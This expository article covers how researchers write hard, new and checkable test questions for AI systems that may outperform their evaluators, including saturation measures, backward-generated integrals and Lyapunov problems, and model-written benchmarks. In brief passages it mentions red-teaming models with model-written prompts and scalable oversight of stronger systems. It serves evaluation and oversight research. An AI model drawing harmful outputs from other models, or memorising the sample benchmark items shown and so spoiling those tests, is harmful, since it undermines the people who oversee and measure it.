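# Generating hard, new test questions for AI systems stronger than their evaluators

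## What a test question must do when the tested system is stronger than its evaluator

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the responses, that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. Most benchmarks for language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write text of their own) resemble school exams. A question writer writes a question and records the correct answer in a key. The system being tested, called the solver, responds, and an evaluator, which may be a person, another model or both, marks the response against the key. This works in schools because teachers know more than their pupils. In some fields, especially mathematics, the best language models now match or surpass most of the people who could examine them. Researchers have therefore had to ask how to write a fair question for such a system and how to know that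 the answer is right.

The most obvious use for hard questions is to measure what a system can do. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) argues that evaluation is a form of prediction, because anyone who declares a system fit for a purpose is forecasting how it will perform on future tasks. A test full of easy questions gives little basis for a forecast about difficult ones. Researchers who design supervision methods also need hard questions. To show that a person with some aid can catch a model's mistakes, they have to test the aid on work the person could not judge alone. The need continues after a system is released. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) warns that testing before release does not establish an upper limit on ability if a system can improve through repeated attempts at a task. The research institute looks for such learning by having models replay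 a long strategy board game, and has so far seen little or none. If that changed, overseers would have to spot-check systems in use by mixing new questions with known answers into the systems' ordinary work.

### How quickly hard tests wear out

Expert-written questions do not stay hard for long. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of graduate-level questions across the sciences and humanities released in early 2025. The organisers removed any question that a leading model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). The best score at launch was 8.3%. By 12 February 2026 it had risen to 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, compared with roughly 90% for human experts in their own subjects.

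Scores rose faster on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an account of runs from October 2025, reports a record of 13%, set by GPT-5 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro raised it to 38% in 2026, and OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% for the company's newest model. The last figure comes from a corrected edition of the test, so repaired questions may account for part of the final jump. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast among Epoch AI staff, the host says most benchmarks stay useful for months and the best for a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, counts GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions from the end of 2023, as a success because models took about two years to exhaust it.

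Researchers call this saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a saturated test as one that can no longer tell the top models apart, with scores close to the highest anyone has observed. Those scores need not be at human level or 100%, though people often take the word to mean that. If the top models bunch together at a low score, the paper calls it stagnation. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, divided by the standard error of that gap. The index runs from near 0, when the models are clearly separate, to 1, when nothing separates them. On a test of 400 questions with the best model at 60% and the fifth at 30%, the formula gives about 0.02. With 95% and 92%, it gives about 0.86. By this measure, nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks in the study showed saturation, and older benchmarks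 showed it more often.

The "nearly half" figure is less certain than it looks. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions in the standard error, so a test of 400 questions counts as if it had 20. Counting all 400 would lower the index for the 95-against-92 case from 0.86 to about 0.05. Their own sensitivity check also shows that the categories are unstable. The ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated barely changes (a rank correlation of 0.92), but fewer than one in five benchmarks stays in the same one of their five saturation bands.

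### Four requirements, and what "hard" means

To remain useful, a test question must meet four requirements. It must be hard for the solver, or every strong model will get it right. It must be new to the solver, or a correct answer may only show recall. It must be well posed, which means that it has one reading, contains the information a solver needs and has an answer. It must also be gradable, meaning that someone can establish whether a response is correct. Humanity's Last Exam set similar requirements, asking for solutions that were "unambiguous and easily verifiable" and that a quick internet search would not turn up.

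Difficulty sounds like a property of the question. For testing purposes it is a relation between a question and a set of solvers. Educational testers have long used a formula for it, the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. The model gives each solver an ability s and each question a difficulty d on the same scale, and sets the chance of a correct answer at

P = 1 / (1 + e^-(s - d)).

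A solver whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. The predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of them. A difficulty of 6 therefore means nothing unless we know which solvers were used to set the scale. Suppose two solvers, with abilities of 0 and 2, answer questions at three levels of difficulty.

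| Question difficulty | Chance for solver of ability 0 | Chance for solver of ability 2 | Expected correct answers on 100 such questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| -3 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 95 and 99 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 27 and 73 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.018 | fewer than 1 and about 2 |

A hundred questions of difficulty 1 clearly show which solver is stronger. A hundred easy ones produce a gap of four, which could be luck. Burden likewise observes that two systems scoring 99% need not have the same capabilities. Very hard questions don't separate the solvers either, because both miss nearly all of them. When no solver has ever answered a question, the results show only that its difficulty is above the solvers' abilities. Its difficulty could be 6 or 60, or the question could have no correct answer.

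The formula does not account for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, and it assumes that all questions separate strong from weak solvers equally sharply. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) describes a common extension that drops that assumption by giving each question its own discrimination value.

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the Rasch model to estimate question difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks. They then compared these estimates with human measures of difficulty such as school grade, expert rating, length and number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were close to zero. The number of steps correlated moderately with difficulty on one set of mathematics problems (0.49) but not on another (-0.08).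 A question writer therefore cannot rely on intuition about what is hard, and has to try the question on models. The difficulty estimates did carry over to a family of newer models left out of the fit, but a model far stronger than all the others would still be hard to place on the scale, because there are few questions at that end.

### What counts as new

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close relatives of them, in a model's training data. A score on a contaminated test reflects both memory and ability, in unknown proportions. Fixed public tests are the most exposed because developers may unintentionally train later models on them. In *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) call for tests that evaluators keep renewing.

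Keeping questions secret is the easier defence against memorisation. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and could see 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI kept the other 20 private, so it can compare scores on the two groups. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, the reverse of what memorisation would produce. Epoch AI does not treat the difference as statistically significant, and with so few problems the comparison could reveal only a large leak. Secrecy also doesn't keep a test hard, because models can get better at a kind of question without having seen the specific ones on the test. Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests saturated much like public ones, but only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence. In the same study, curation by experts did seem to help tests resist saturation.

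A question can be absent from the training data and still require nothing new of the solver. The easiest way to write such a question is to change the numbers in an old one. If a problem about two trains is given new speeds, the same steps still solve it. A writer can instead combine skills that the solver has learned only separately. The most demanding questions require a method the solver has never seen, because the familiar methods fail or take impossibly long.

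Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, built mathematics problems along similar lines. In their mildest category, the problems get larger as well as using new numbers. For example, a model trains on counting rectangles inside an octagon and is then tested on a twelve-sided figure. To test whether a model can combine skills, they train it separately on common divisors of whole numbers and on factoring polynomials, then have it find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Their example of a problem that needs a new method starts with counting the five-letter words that can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's, which can be solved by working through the cases. The test problem is to count the words of length n that can be formed from n − 1 copies each of three letters. Going case by case becomes impractical as n grows, but a shorter method is to count all 3^n possible words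 and subtract the 3 that repeat a single letter throughout.

Sun and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by rewarding correct answers on the practice problems. It improved on harder versions of familiar problems, by 53 percentage points in one family of logic puzzles. It rarely combined skills it had learned separately, and on problems that needed a new method, its accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Systems in 2026 are far larger, so these scores are weak evidence of their limits, but the study's design is still useful. Sun and colleagues controlled the training just before the test, so they could say in what way a question was new to the model. Outside evaluators of a commercial system usually can't determine this. Epoch AI works around the problem by using puzzles from a game it does not name, which developers are unlikely to have trained on. Models have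 improved at those puzzles anyway, so a question can be new and still be easy.

### Why the requirements conflict

Each of the four requirements is easy to meet alone, but meeting them all together is difficult. Vague wording is enough to make a question hard, and existing textbooks are full of questions that are well posed and gradable. As a question gets harder, fewer people can solve it, so fewer can confirm the answer key. As it gets newer, there are fewer earlier solutions to compare the key with. In the extreme case, only the system under test can answer the question.

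Selecting for difficulty increases the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the organisers keep only those that a leading model appears to get wrong. If the model correctly answers 90% of the 950 sound questions, 95 of those remain. Nearly all of the 50 bad ones remain too, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. About a third of the finished test then has wrong keys, compared with one in twenty of the submissions. If the model answers 99% of the sound questions correctly, the share rises to about five in six. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens to any test whose builders filter this way without further checks, and the effect grows as models improve.

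Careful review can delay the problem for a while, but it is expensive. GPQA paid several experts to review each question and to attempt one another's. This kind of review only works if the reviewers can solve the question, or at least follow a solution. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on how people might supervise AI systems whose work they cannot judge unaided, Leike wants test tasks that come from the real world, are too difficult for people to evaluate directly, and still have some known truth to mark against. "This is the whole problem", he says, because a task with the first two properties tends to lack the third. Burnham has met a version of this problem at Epoch AI while assembling a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems. Writing the checking programs is manageable, but the bottleneck is thinking of problems that are unsolved, interesting and still checkable.

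### When checking is easier than answering

Such problems exist because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well someone can produce an answer and how well they can check one. Leike gives the example of a smartphone buyer, who can work out which phone she prefers without being able to build any of them. In a clearer example from mathematics, finding a root of a complicated polynomial may take skill, but checking a proposed root only takes substituting it and seeing whether the result is zero.

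Some tasks are as hard to check as to solve, or harder. Leike notes that signing your own name takes a second, while deciding whether a given scribble is your signature is harder. Counting the rectangles in a twelve-sided figure is also hard to check. If the solver returns only a number, an evaluator without an answer key has to repeat the count to find out whether it is right.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker supervisor judge and correct a stronger AI system, and many of them try to exploit or widen this gap. Huang and colleagues explain that these methods are needed because developers train models partly on people's judgements of which response is better, and those judgements become unreliable when a task is too hard even for experts. Leike takes the case of a model that writes an entire code base. A person reading it alone will miss bugs. If a second model points to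 a line and supplies an input that makes the program fail, the person can run the program and confirm that the code is faulty. If the second model finds nothing, the code may still contain bugs that it missed.

To test a system stronger than itself, an overseer must both set new questions and mark the answers. Either task is easy alone. Anyone can give a model a famous unsolved conjecture without being able to mark its answer, or mark a test whose answer key has been public for years. The overseer needs to do both with the same questions, at a difficulty where the strongest solvers sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

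## Building a question from an answer already known

An overseer weaker than the solver can write a question it couldn't answer itself, and still be certain of the correct answer, by choosing that answer first. It picks an object, applies an operation that is easy to carry out and hard to undo, and asks the solver to recover the original object. Researchers call this backward generation.

Calculus supplies one such operation. Differentiating an expression takes a few fixed rules, but integration, the reverse, has no short recipe. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, note that the complete description of one general integration algorithm runs to more than 100 pages. Suppose the writer starts from x² sin(ln x). By the product rule, its derivative is

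2x sin(ln x) + x cos(ln x).

The writer shows the solver only 2x sin(ln x) + x cos(ln x) and asks for its integral. The correct answer is x² sin(ln x) plus any constant. A solver may write the same function in another form, so the evaluator should differentiate the response and compare the result with the expression in the question.

Multiplication works the same way. The product of the primes 1009 and 1013 is 1,022,117, and the question is which two primes produced it. A solver who tries 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on has to test 169 primes before one divides it exactly. Longer primes widen the gap in difficulty between setting the question and answering it. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no publicly known method would let today's computers recover well-chosen primes of that size from their product.

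So the writer need not be stronger than the solver, or even able to attempt the question. The writer knows that the recorded answer is right, but not whether it is the only right answer or whether it is hard to find. Both examples are easier than they look. The number 1,022,117 is 4 less than 1011², so it is a difference of two squares and factors into (1011 − 2)(1011 + 2). The same method factors the product of any two primes that differ by 4, however long they are. In the integral, the term 2x sin(ln x) comes from differentiating x² in the product rule, so an alert student can guess the answer. The writer can hide that clue by writing the integrand as √5 · x sin(ln x + arctan ½).

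### Integrals and stability problems

Lample and Charton used backward generation to make training data for a small transformer. Their program built random expressions with up to 15 operations, differentiated each one, simplified the result and stored it with the original expression, producing 40 million pairs. They then tested the trained model on 500 integrals of the same kind, and its first guess was right 98.4% of the time. Making these integrals required only differentiation, yet Mathematica, a leading commercial program for integration, solved only 84.0% of them with 30 seconds per question.

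Some of that difficulty came from how the problems were written. One integral that Mathematica could not solve had a degree-eight polynomial under a square root. When Lample and Charton rewrote the polynomial as 1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)², Mathematica solved the integral.

They also worked forwards. They wrote random functions, used the free program SymPy to integrate them, and discarded those it could not integrate. A third method used integration by parts to derive new integrals from ones already in the collection. Comparing models trained on different mixtures of these questions exposed a serious weakness. In the table, a model gets credit if any of its 50 best guesses is correct.

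| Training questions | Score on forward-made questions | Score on backward-made questions |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 96.2% | 17.2% |
| Backward only | 27.5% | 99.7% |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% |

An evaluator who saw only the backward-made test would have concluded that the second model had nearly mastered integration. Differentiating usually makes an expression longer, so backward-made questions averaged 70 symbols and their answers 21. Forward-made questions averaged 19 symbols and their answers 50. The model had learned from the backward-made questions that integrating shortens an expression, and it failed on simple functions such as x⁵ sin(x), whose integrals are long. A random generator almost never starts from an answer of that form. The forward-made set is no more representative, because it contains only functions that SymPy can integrate,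 and SymPy solved just 30% of the backward-made questions.

*Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses* (2021) raised the score to 99.79% by combining eight models and keeping an answer whose derivative matched the question. Mathematica scored 98.30% in that comparison, so its earlier 84.0% probably reflects the questions and time limit as much as the software. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) argues that Lample and Charton's methods produce training and test expressions that are far too similar. According to *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026), differentiating a response does not always settle whether it is right, because the evaluator also needs good software to simplify the result.

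*Global Lyapunov functions* (Alfarano, Charton and Hayat, 2024) applies the idea to finding Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system is stable. Each question is a system of equations that describes how several quantities change over time. The system is stable if it stays close to its resting point whenever it starts close enough. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, grows without limit far away, and never increases as the system moves, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Aleksandr Lyapunov published the criterion in 1892, but nobody has found a general way to construct V.

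Constructing a system for a given V is much easier. Take V = x² + y². Its gradient, the direction in which V rises fastest, is (2x, 2y). The writer needs a motion that never goes uphill, and can assemble it from two pieces. The first points downhill, for example (−x, −y). The second runs at right angles to the gradient, for example x² times (−y, x), and leaves V unchanged. Added together they give

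x′ = −x − x²y and y′ = −y + x³,

where the dash marks a rate of change. The solver sees these two equations and has to find V.

Alfarano and colleagues' program follows the same plan but makes its choices at random. It draws a V that meets the conditions, computes the gradient, picks random directions perpendicular to it, scales the downhill piece by random non-negative functions, adds everything up and simplifies. These steps help keep the finished question from revealing V. If the program used the downhill piece alone, the solver would only have to integrate to find V. If it gave the perpendicular directions a length of one, as textbooks recommend, the length of the gradient would appear in the denominators and give the solver a clue to V.

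The resulting questions were hard for existing methods. The researchers' version of the standard software solved 15% of the polynomial systems built backward from a known answer, while a transformer trained on such systems solved 99%. The researchers also gave 25 master's students 30 minutes to solve three systems each, all of which the standard software could solve. The students solved 9.33% of them, while the best model solved 84% of systems of that kind.

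The careful disguise seems to have helped. The model trained only on backward-made systems solved 73% of forward-made ones with a known Lyapunov function. The drop was much smaller than the one Lample and Charton saw, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. The model scored only 35% on a related task, finding functions that may touch zero away from the resting point. Adding 300 examples of that task to a training set of a million raised the score to 89%, so most of the failure came from the narrow training sample.

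Alfarano and colleagues also tested random polynomial systems with up to five equations. Their best model found a valid Lyapunov function for 10.1% of them, and the best competing tool found one for 2.1%. The highest possible score is unknown, because many of the remaining systems may be unstable and have no Lyapunov function. When a question is built backward from a known answer, a solution certainly exists, so any failure is the solver's.

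### Questions with adjustable difficulty

A program can also generate unlimited questions and let the evaluator choose how hard they are. The simplest programs vary only the names and numbers. *Infinite Problem Generator* (Sharan, Hebbale and Kumar, 2026) cites *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that models often failed after such changes. Other programs enlarge the problem. *OMEGA* (Sun and colleagues), for example, moves from an octagon to a twelve-sided figure.

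*BeyondBench* (2025) tested 101 models and covers a wider range, from elementary tasks to NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. A problem of this type might start with a list of 40 numbers. The writer picks five, adds them up and asks which five give that total. Setting the question takes one addition, but there are 658,008 ways to choose five numbers from 40. Another five may give the same total, so a fair evaluator has to accept any five that add up correctly. The *BeyondBench* program therefore checks that the solution is unique or lists every solution.

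An evaluator can use such a program to enlarge the problems until solvers succeed about half the time, the rate at which questions best distinguish stronger solvers from weaker ones. Kordi and colleagues found that the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty, so the evaluator still has to find the right size by testing.

It is less clear what the harder settings measure. Suppose a solver gets each step of a calculation right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete eight steps correctly 66% of the time. A solver that is right 99.9% of the time per step will do so 99% of the time, so the same questions no longer challenge it. The evaluator can ask for 1,000 steps, which lowers the second solver's success rate to 37%, but the test then measures how long the solver can work without a mistake. Eventually the working becomes too long to fit in the response, so the *BeyondBench*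 evaluation leaves out any problem whose shortest solution exceeds a model's output limit. Questions that are hard because they require search have a similar drawback. A solver allowed to run code can try all 658,008 choices in moments, while one that isn't will struggle, even if it understands the mathematics better.

### Assembling a question from checked parts

Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025), in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, extend the idea to tasks written in ordinary language. They point out that if a model writes a hard question and then solves it to get the answer key, the question must be one the model can solve. In their framework, CHASE, a model starts with a simple question and answer, then adds steps or text that make the answer harder to find. Other models check each small addition.

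The mathematics version starts from a school word problem whose answer is known, such as that Jack has 4 pens. The generating model writes a continuation that relies on this answer without stating it, such as asking how many pens Jill has if she has three times as many as Jack has now. Two other models check the continuation with the 4 supplied. If either disagrees with the proposed answer of 12, the program discards the continuation and tries again. Otherwise it joins the two texts, deletes the intermediate question and repeats the process, up to a depth of eight. The checkers therefore handle only one easy step at a time, while a model solving the finished question must get every step right.

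For programming, the generating model first writes many small functions. The program then shows it ten of them, and the model writes a larger function that uses at least four. It also writes a description of the larger function and a test for it. The solver must write the larger function from the description, and gets the useful small functions scattered among 100 irrelevant ones. In the third version, the model invents a question whose answer has several parts, such as how a tenant can refuse a rent increase. It then writes documents that contain those parts, and other documents full of similar but irrelevant facts.

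Of 15 models, all from 2024, the best scored 65.4% on the mathematics, 38.2% on the programming and 63.2% on the documents. Those scores are now out of date, but the manual checks are still relevant to the method. Patel and colleagues examined 100 questions of each type and found 7 errors in the mathematics, 3 in the programming and 6 in the documents. When they simply asked a model for harder mathematics problems, 34 of 100 were faulty and the leading models scored between 82.5% and 88.9%.

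The procedure itself accounts for only part of the difficulty. The researchers built about 1,500 mathematics problems, then discarded roughly three-quarters of those that the generating model, GPT-4o-mini, could solve, which left 500. This implies that GPT-4o-mini had solved nearly nine in ten of the original problems. It scored 48.4% on the finished test. The figures are round, but the chains alone were clearly not very hard even for the model that wrote them. The programming problems were harder before filtering. The filter removed only 90 of 590, about half of those the model had solved, which implies an initial score of around 30%.

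Filtering also concentrates errors. If all the faulty mathematics problems survived filtering, a 7% error rate in the final 500 corresponds to just over 2% in the original 1,500. Scores on the programming and document tasks also fell as the researchers added more irrelevant text, in some cases by as much as 70% beyond 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). This is a useful measure of how well a model reads long files, but the added text doesn't change the reasoning a question requires.

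### Physics problems from chains of equations

Physics has many equations that can be combined into a question because they share a quantity. *Agentic Retrieval and Reinforcement Learned Equation Chains* (Mittra, 2026) represents the equations of a topic as a network, linking any two that share a variable. The program starts at a random equation and follows links. Each shared variable it crosses becomes an unknown, and the last equation contributes one more, so there are always as many unknowns as equations.

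Force equals mass times acceleration (F = ma), for example, shares the acceleration a with the distance formula S = ut + ½at², where u is the starting speed and t the time. The program makes a and S the unknowns and supplies a mass of 10 kg, a force of 30 N, a starting speed of 20 m/s and a time of 10 seconds. A language model turns these into a story about a truck. The solver has to find the truck's acceleration, 3 m/s², and then use it to find the distance travelled, 350 metres. The program also learns from ratings which chains tend to produce good problems.

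Fifty engineering students rated the chained problems 1.75 for hardness on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.48 for problems that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote without a chain. They judged 91.4% of the chained problems solvable, compared with 94.2% of the others. A second language model tried to solve each problem and revised the ones it couldn't solve, but Mittra doesn't report any solver's scores, so the ratings show only that the problems look hard to students.

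Even the solvability ratings are questionable. In Mittra's sample form, a student accepted a question that gives a golf ball's launch speed, launch angle and bounce height and asks for its mass, which can't be worked out from those facts. The same student gave the highest hardness rating to a chained problem about a bomb dropped from an accelerating plane. The problem asks how far the bomb travels but doesn't give the plane's speed. Mittra acknowledges that the language model sometimes leaves out variables when it writes the story.

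Matching the number of unknowns to the number of equations doesn't guarantee an answer either. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 10 m/s stops after 10 metres, so the question of when it reaches 20 metres has no answer. Mittra's framework includes an optional numerical check that the equations can be solved, but the experiments did not use it.

Sharan and colleagues begin with 165 textbook mechanics problems and store the relevant formulas as small Python functions. A language model picks three to five formulas, writes a new problem around them and supplies a solution program that may call only those functions. Every program has to run without errors and give a finite, physically sensible number, or the model tries again. Each accepted problem took between 22 and 122 calls to the language model, and the final collection holds 1,335 problems.

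A program that runs may still answer a different question from the one in the story. When Sharan and colleagues had another model audit the collection, more than 99% of problems with two or three formulas were valid. About 15% of those with four or more had a mismatch, typically because the solution found the intermediate quantities but not the one the problem asked for. The paper uses the length of the solution program as a measure of difficulty because it rises almost linearly with the number of formulas. But a program that calls more functions is bound to be longer, and no solver scores support the claim that longer programs mean harder problems.

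Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TIRE*, compute each answer before writing the problem. A language model turns each formula into a program, which must pass tests worked out separately from the formula. The program computes the answer for chosen inputs, and a language model then writes a problem around the inputs and the answer. This produced 19,144 problems from 3,051 formulas. The arithmetic is highly reliable, but the wording could still be wrong, so a strong model solves each problem without seeing the answer, and Wu and colleagues keep only the problems where its result is within 5% of the computed answer.

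The filter works well for training data, which was its purpose. It would not work for a test of the strongest systems, because every problem it keeps is one that an existing model has solved. Without the filter, a test builder would keep the hard problems, mixed with ones whose story does not match the program. Starting from the answer therefore helps most when the question can stay in symbols, as integrals and factoring problems do. Once a language model has to put the question into words, the test builder is sure of the number but not that it answers the question as worded.

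### Practice and subjects without a generator

Anyone who can use a generator to test a model can also use it to train one. Models trained on Wu and colleagues' problems averaged 2.86 percentage points more on four physics benchmarks than models trained on an equal number of problems from the strongest rival collection. Lample and Charton's model reached 99.7% after practice on a single generator. Even if a public generator's questions are new, a developer may have trained on millions of similar ones. Keeping the generator private helps, as does adding questions made in a different way, such as the forward-made integrals. Including problems that need a method outside the training set could also help, since practice rarely improved Sun and colleagues' model on such problems.

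Backward generation also requires a subject with an exact operation that is easy in one direction. Algebra, calculus, physics formulas and computer programs have many such operations, while history, law and medicine have few. Models that set one another programming puzzles also use these operations. CHASE works around this shortage by inventing documents in which the chosen answer is true, but only other models check that no document contains an extra correct point. The evaluator then needs another model to mark the written responses, and on 100 of them its verdict matched the majority of three human markers 91% of the time. Picking a verdict first and then asking whether a clinical trial supports its conclusion doesn't help either, because no mechanical step can produce a trial for which the chosen verdict is certainly right. A writer can plant a known flaw in a sound trial report and ask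 the solver to find it, but that tests only for flaws the writer could think of.

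## Having a language model write the questions

A language model can write questions quickly and cheaply on any subject. This includes subjects such as history, law and medicine, where an evaluator can seldom choose an answer first and build a question around it. Early work used models to look for bad behaviour. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez et al., 2022) used one model to write prompts meant to draw harmful responses from another. Later that year, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) used models to write whole sets of questions about how models behave. Questions with a right answer are harder to produce, because someone has to establish the answer.

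In most systems, the builder chooses a topic or skill, and a model drafts a question and works out an answer. A program then discards questions that look faulty or too easy, a model may revise the rest to make them harder, and people check some or all of the result.

### Choosing a topic

The simplest method is to ask a model for difficult topics. When Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) tried this with GPT-4 in *AutoBencher*, the model tended to propose well-known subjects that were too easy. Their system instead searches for topics and compares them on three measures.

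- Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. If the best model answers 56% correctly, the difficulty is 0.44.
- Separability is the average distance between the models' scores and their mean.
- Novelty is based on a prediction. The program uses each model's scores on older tests to predict its score on the new questions. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores, so it is 0 if the models finish in the predicted order and 2 if they finish in exactly the reverse order.

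The program maximizes the sum of novelty, difficulty and ten times separability. The factor of ten puts the three on a similar scale. Suppose three models score 90%, 70% and 50% on one topic and 40%, 38% and 36% on another. Without novelty, the first topic's total is 0.10 + 1.33 = 1.43 and the second's is 0.60 + 0.13 = 0.73. The easier topic ranks higher because the models' scores on it are more spread out.

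The search runs for eight rounds. In each, GPT-4 proposes five topics, and the program drops the obscure ones (for factual subjects, those whose Wikipedia article has fewer than 500,000 views). GPT-4 writes 50 questions on each remaining topic, and a second model answers them. The program then shows GPT-4 the second model's scores on all the topics so far, perhaps 90% on the Second World War and 70% on the history of science, and GPT-4 uses them to propose five more. At the end, the program tests the full set of models on every topic, and GPT-4 writes a larger test on the winning topic. A run costs about $15.

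Feedback made the history questions harder. The best model missed 10% of the human-written questions, 26% when GPT-4 chose the topics without feedback, and 44% when it chose them with feedback. These are 2024 results, and today's models would do much better. Li and colleagues report gains in every subject, but their results table gives the multilingual questions a difficulty of only 0.11, compared with 0.61 for the human-written set. The search also found weaknesses that broad tests hide. Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average in economics but sixteenth on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford.

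Like any filter for difficulty, this search favours questions with wrong answer keys. Wrong keys can also scramble the models' ranking, which then counts as novelty. Anyone using these measures therefore needs to check the keys separately.

In *ProEval*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to find weak spots with fewer trials by using earlier test results to predict which questions a system will fail. Their program picks a topic, then gives a language model some known failures as examples for writing harder questions. Picking the topic first keeps the language model from repeatedly writing questions that target the same failure. They report finding failures at two to five times the rate of other methods in which a language model writes the questions.

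### Writing and answering the question

If a model writes both the question and the answer key from memory, the key will contain its mistakes. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the writer information that the solver lacks. For history, economics and science, GPT-4 writes questions from Wikipedia articles that the solver does not see. For mathematics, it writes a program to compute the answer, while the solver must work without one. For other languages, it writes the question in English, where models tend to reason better, and then translates it.

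Online workers who checked the questions found errors in about 5% of them, from 3% in mathematics and economics to 7.2% in science. The rate for history was 6.7%, so faulty questions could explain at most about 15% of the best model's wrong answers in that subject. However, the workers may have been lenient. One of the paper's sample questions asks what happened to ammonoids, extinct relatives of the squid, during the Permian–Triassic extinction. The answer key describes losses ten million years before the main event, so a solver that answers the question as asked would probably be marked wrong.

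*AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024) describes a system that relies on repeated checking and human repair. The system starts from MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. A model labels the problems with the skills they require, which produces a list of 114 skills. For each new question, the system draws one skill from algebra and another at random from a different part of mathematics. The resulting set, MATH², has 210 questions.

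A model first confirms that the two skills are different enough, then writes a question that needs both. It attempts the question without seeing the skill names, under instructions to look for flaws such as missing information. It then judges the question against seven criteria. Finally, it answers the question four more times, and the program drops the question if all four answers differ. Requiring all four to agree would make the answer keys more reliable, but it would also remove many of the questions the test needs, which are those that are hard for the model that wrote them.

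One question from this process is to find the smallest positive whole number k such that k³ − k is divisible by both 9 and 10 and the digits of k add up to a prime. Since k³ − k is (k − 1)k(k + 1), one of these three consecutive numbers must be a multiple of 9. So k leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, and its digit sum leaves the same remainder. The smallest prime that leaves one of these remainders is 17, and the smallest number with that digit sum is 89. 89 works because 88 × 89 × 90 is divisible by 90. Divisibility and digit sums are both school topics, but the solver has to see how the divisibility condition restricts the digit sum.

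Graduate students in computer science then reviewed the questions. They changed 130 of the 210 questions and 97 of the solutions, sometimes to fix a fault and sometimes to make the question harder. One draft question was to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime divisors of 15⁴ + 16⁴, which a model can calculate directly. A reviewer changed it to the sum of the two smallest prime divisors of 23¹⁷ + 17¹⁷. That number has 24 digits, but the sum of two numbers raised to the same odd power is divisible by the sum of the numbers, which is 40 here. The number is therefore divisible by 2 and 5 but, as it happens, not by 3, so the answer is 2 + 5 = 7. After the change, a model can't find the answer by direct calculation unless it can run code.

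Every model scored lower on MATH² than on MATH, and for most of them the new score was close to the square of the old one.

| Model | Score on MATH | That score squared | Score on MATH² |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 85.5% | 73.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 60.1% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 72.7% | 52.9% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.9% | 48.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41.6% | 17.3% | 16.2% |

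The proposed explanation is that each question needs two separate skills. A model that applies each skill correctly with probability p, independently of the other, applies both correctly with probability p². A general increase in difficulty explains the scores less well. On the Rasch scale, an increase large enough to lower GPT-4o from 77.5% to 60.3% would lower Llama 3 70B from 41.6% to about 24%, well above its actual score. This argument is only suggestive, because the reviewers' edits also made the questions harder.

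If the explanation is right, pairing skills makes questions only slightly harder for a strong solver. A model that scores 99% on single skills should score 98% on pairs. The scores in the table come from models from 2024 and early 2025, for which combining two skills could still make questions much harder.

### Making an existing question harder

A model can also revise an old question whose answer people have already established. *HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues, September 2026) uses 200 questions from each of three collections. FinQA questions require calculations from company reports, PubMedQA questions require a yes, no or maybe answer based on a medical abstract, and ContractNLI questions are about whether a contract supports a given statement. The program changes the material the solver reads but keeps the original answer. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the changes, and three sizes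 of Qwen3.5 served as solvers.

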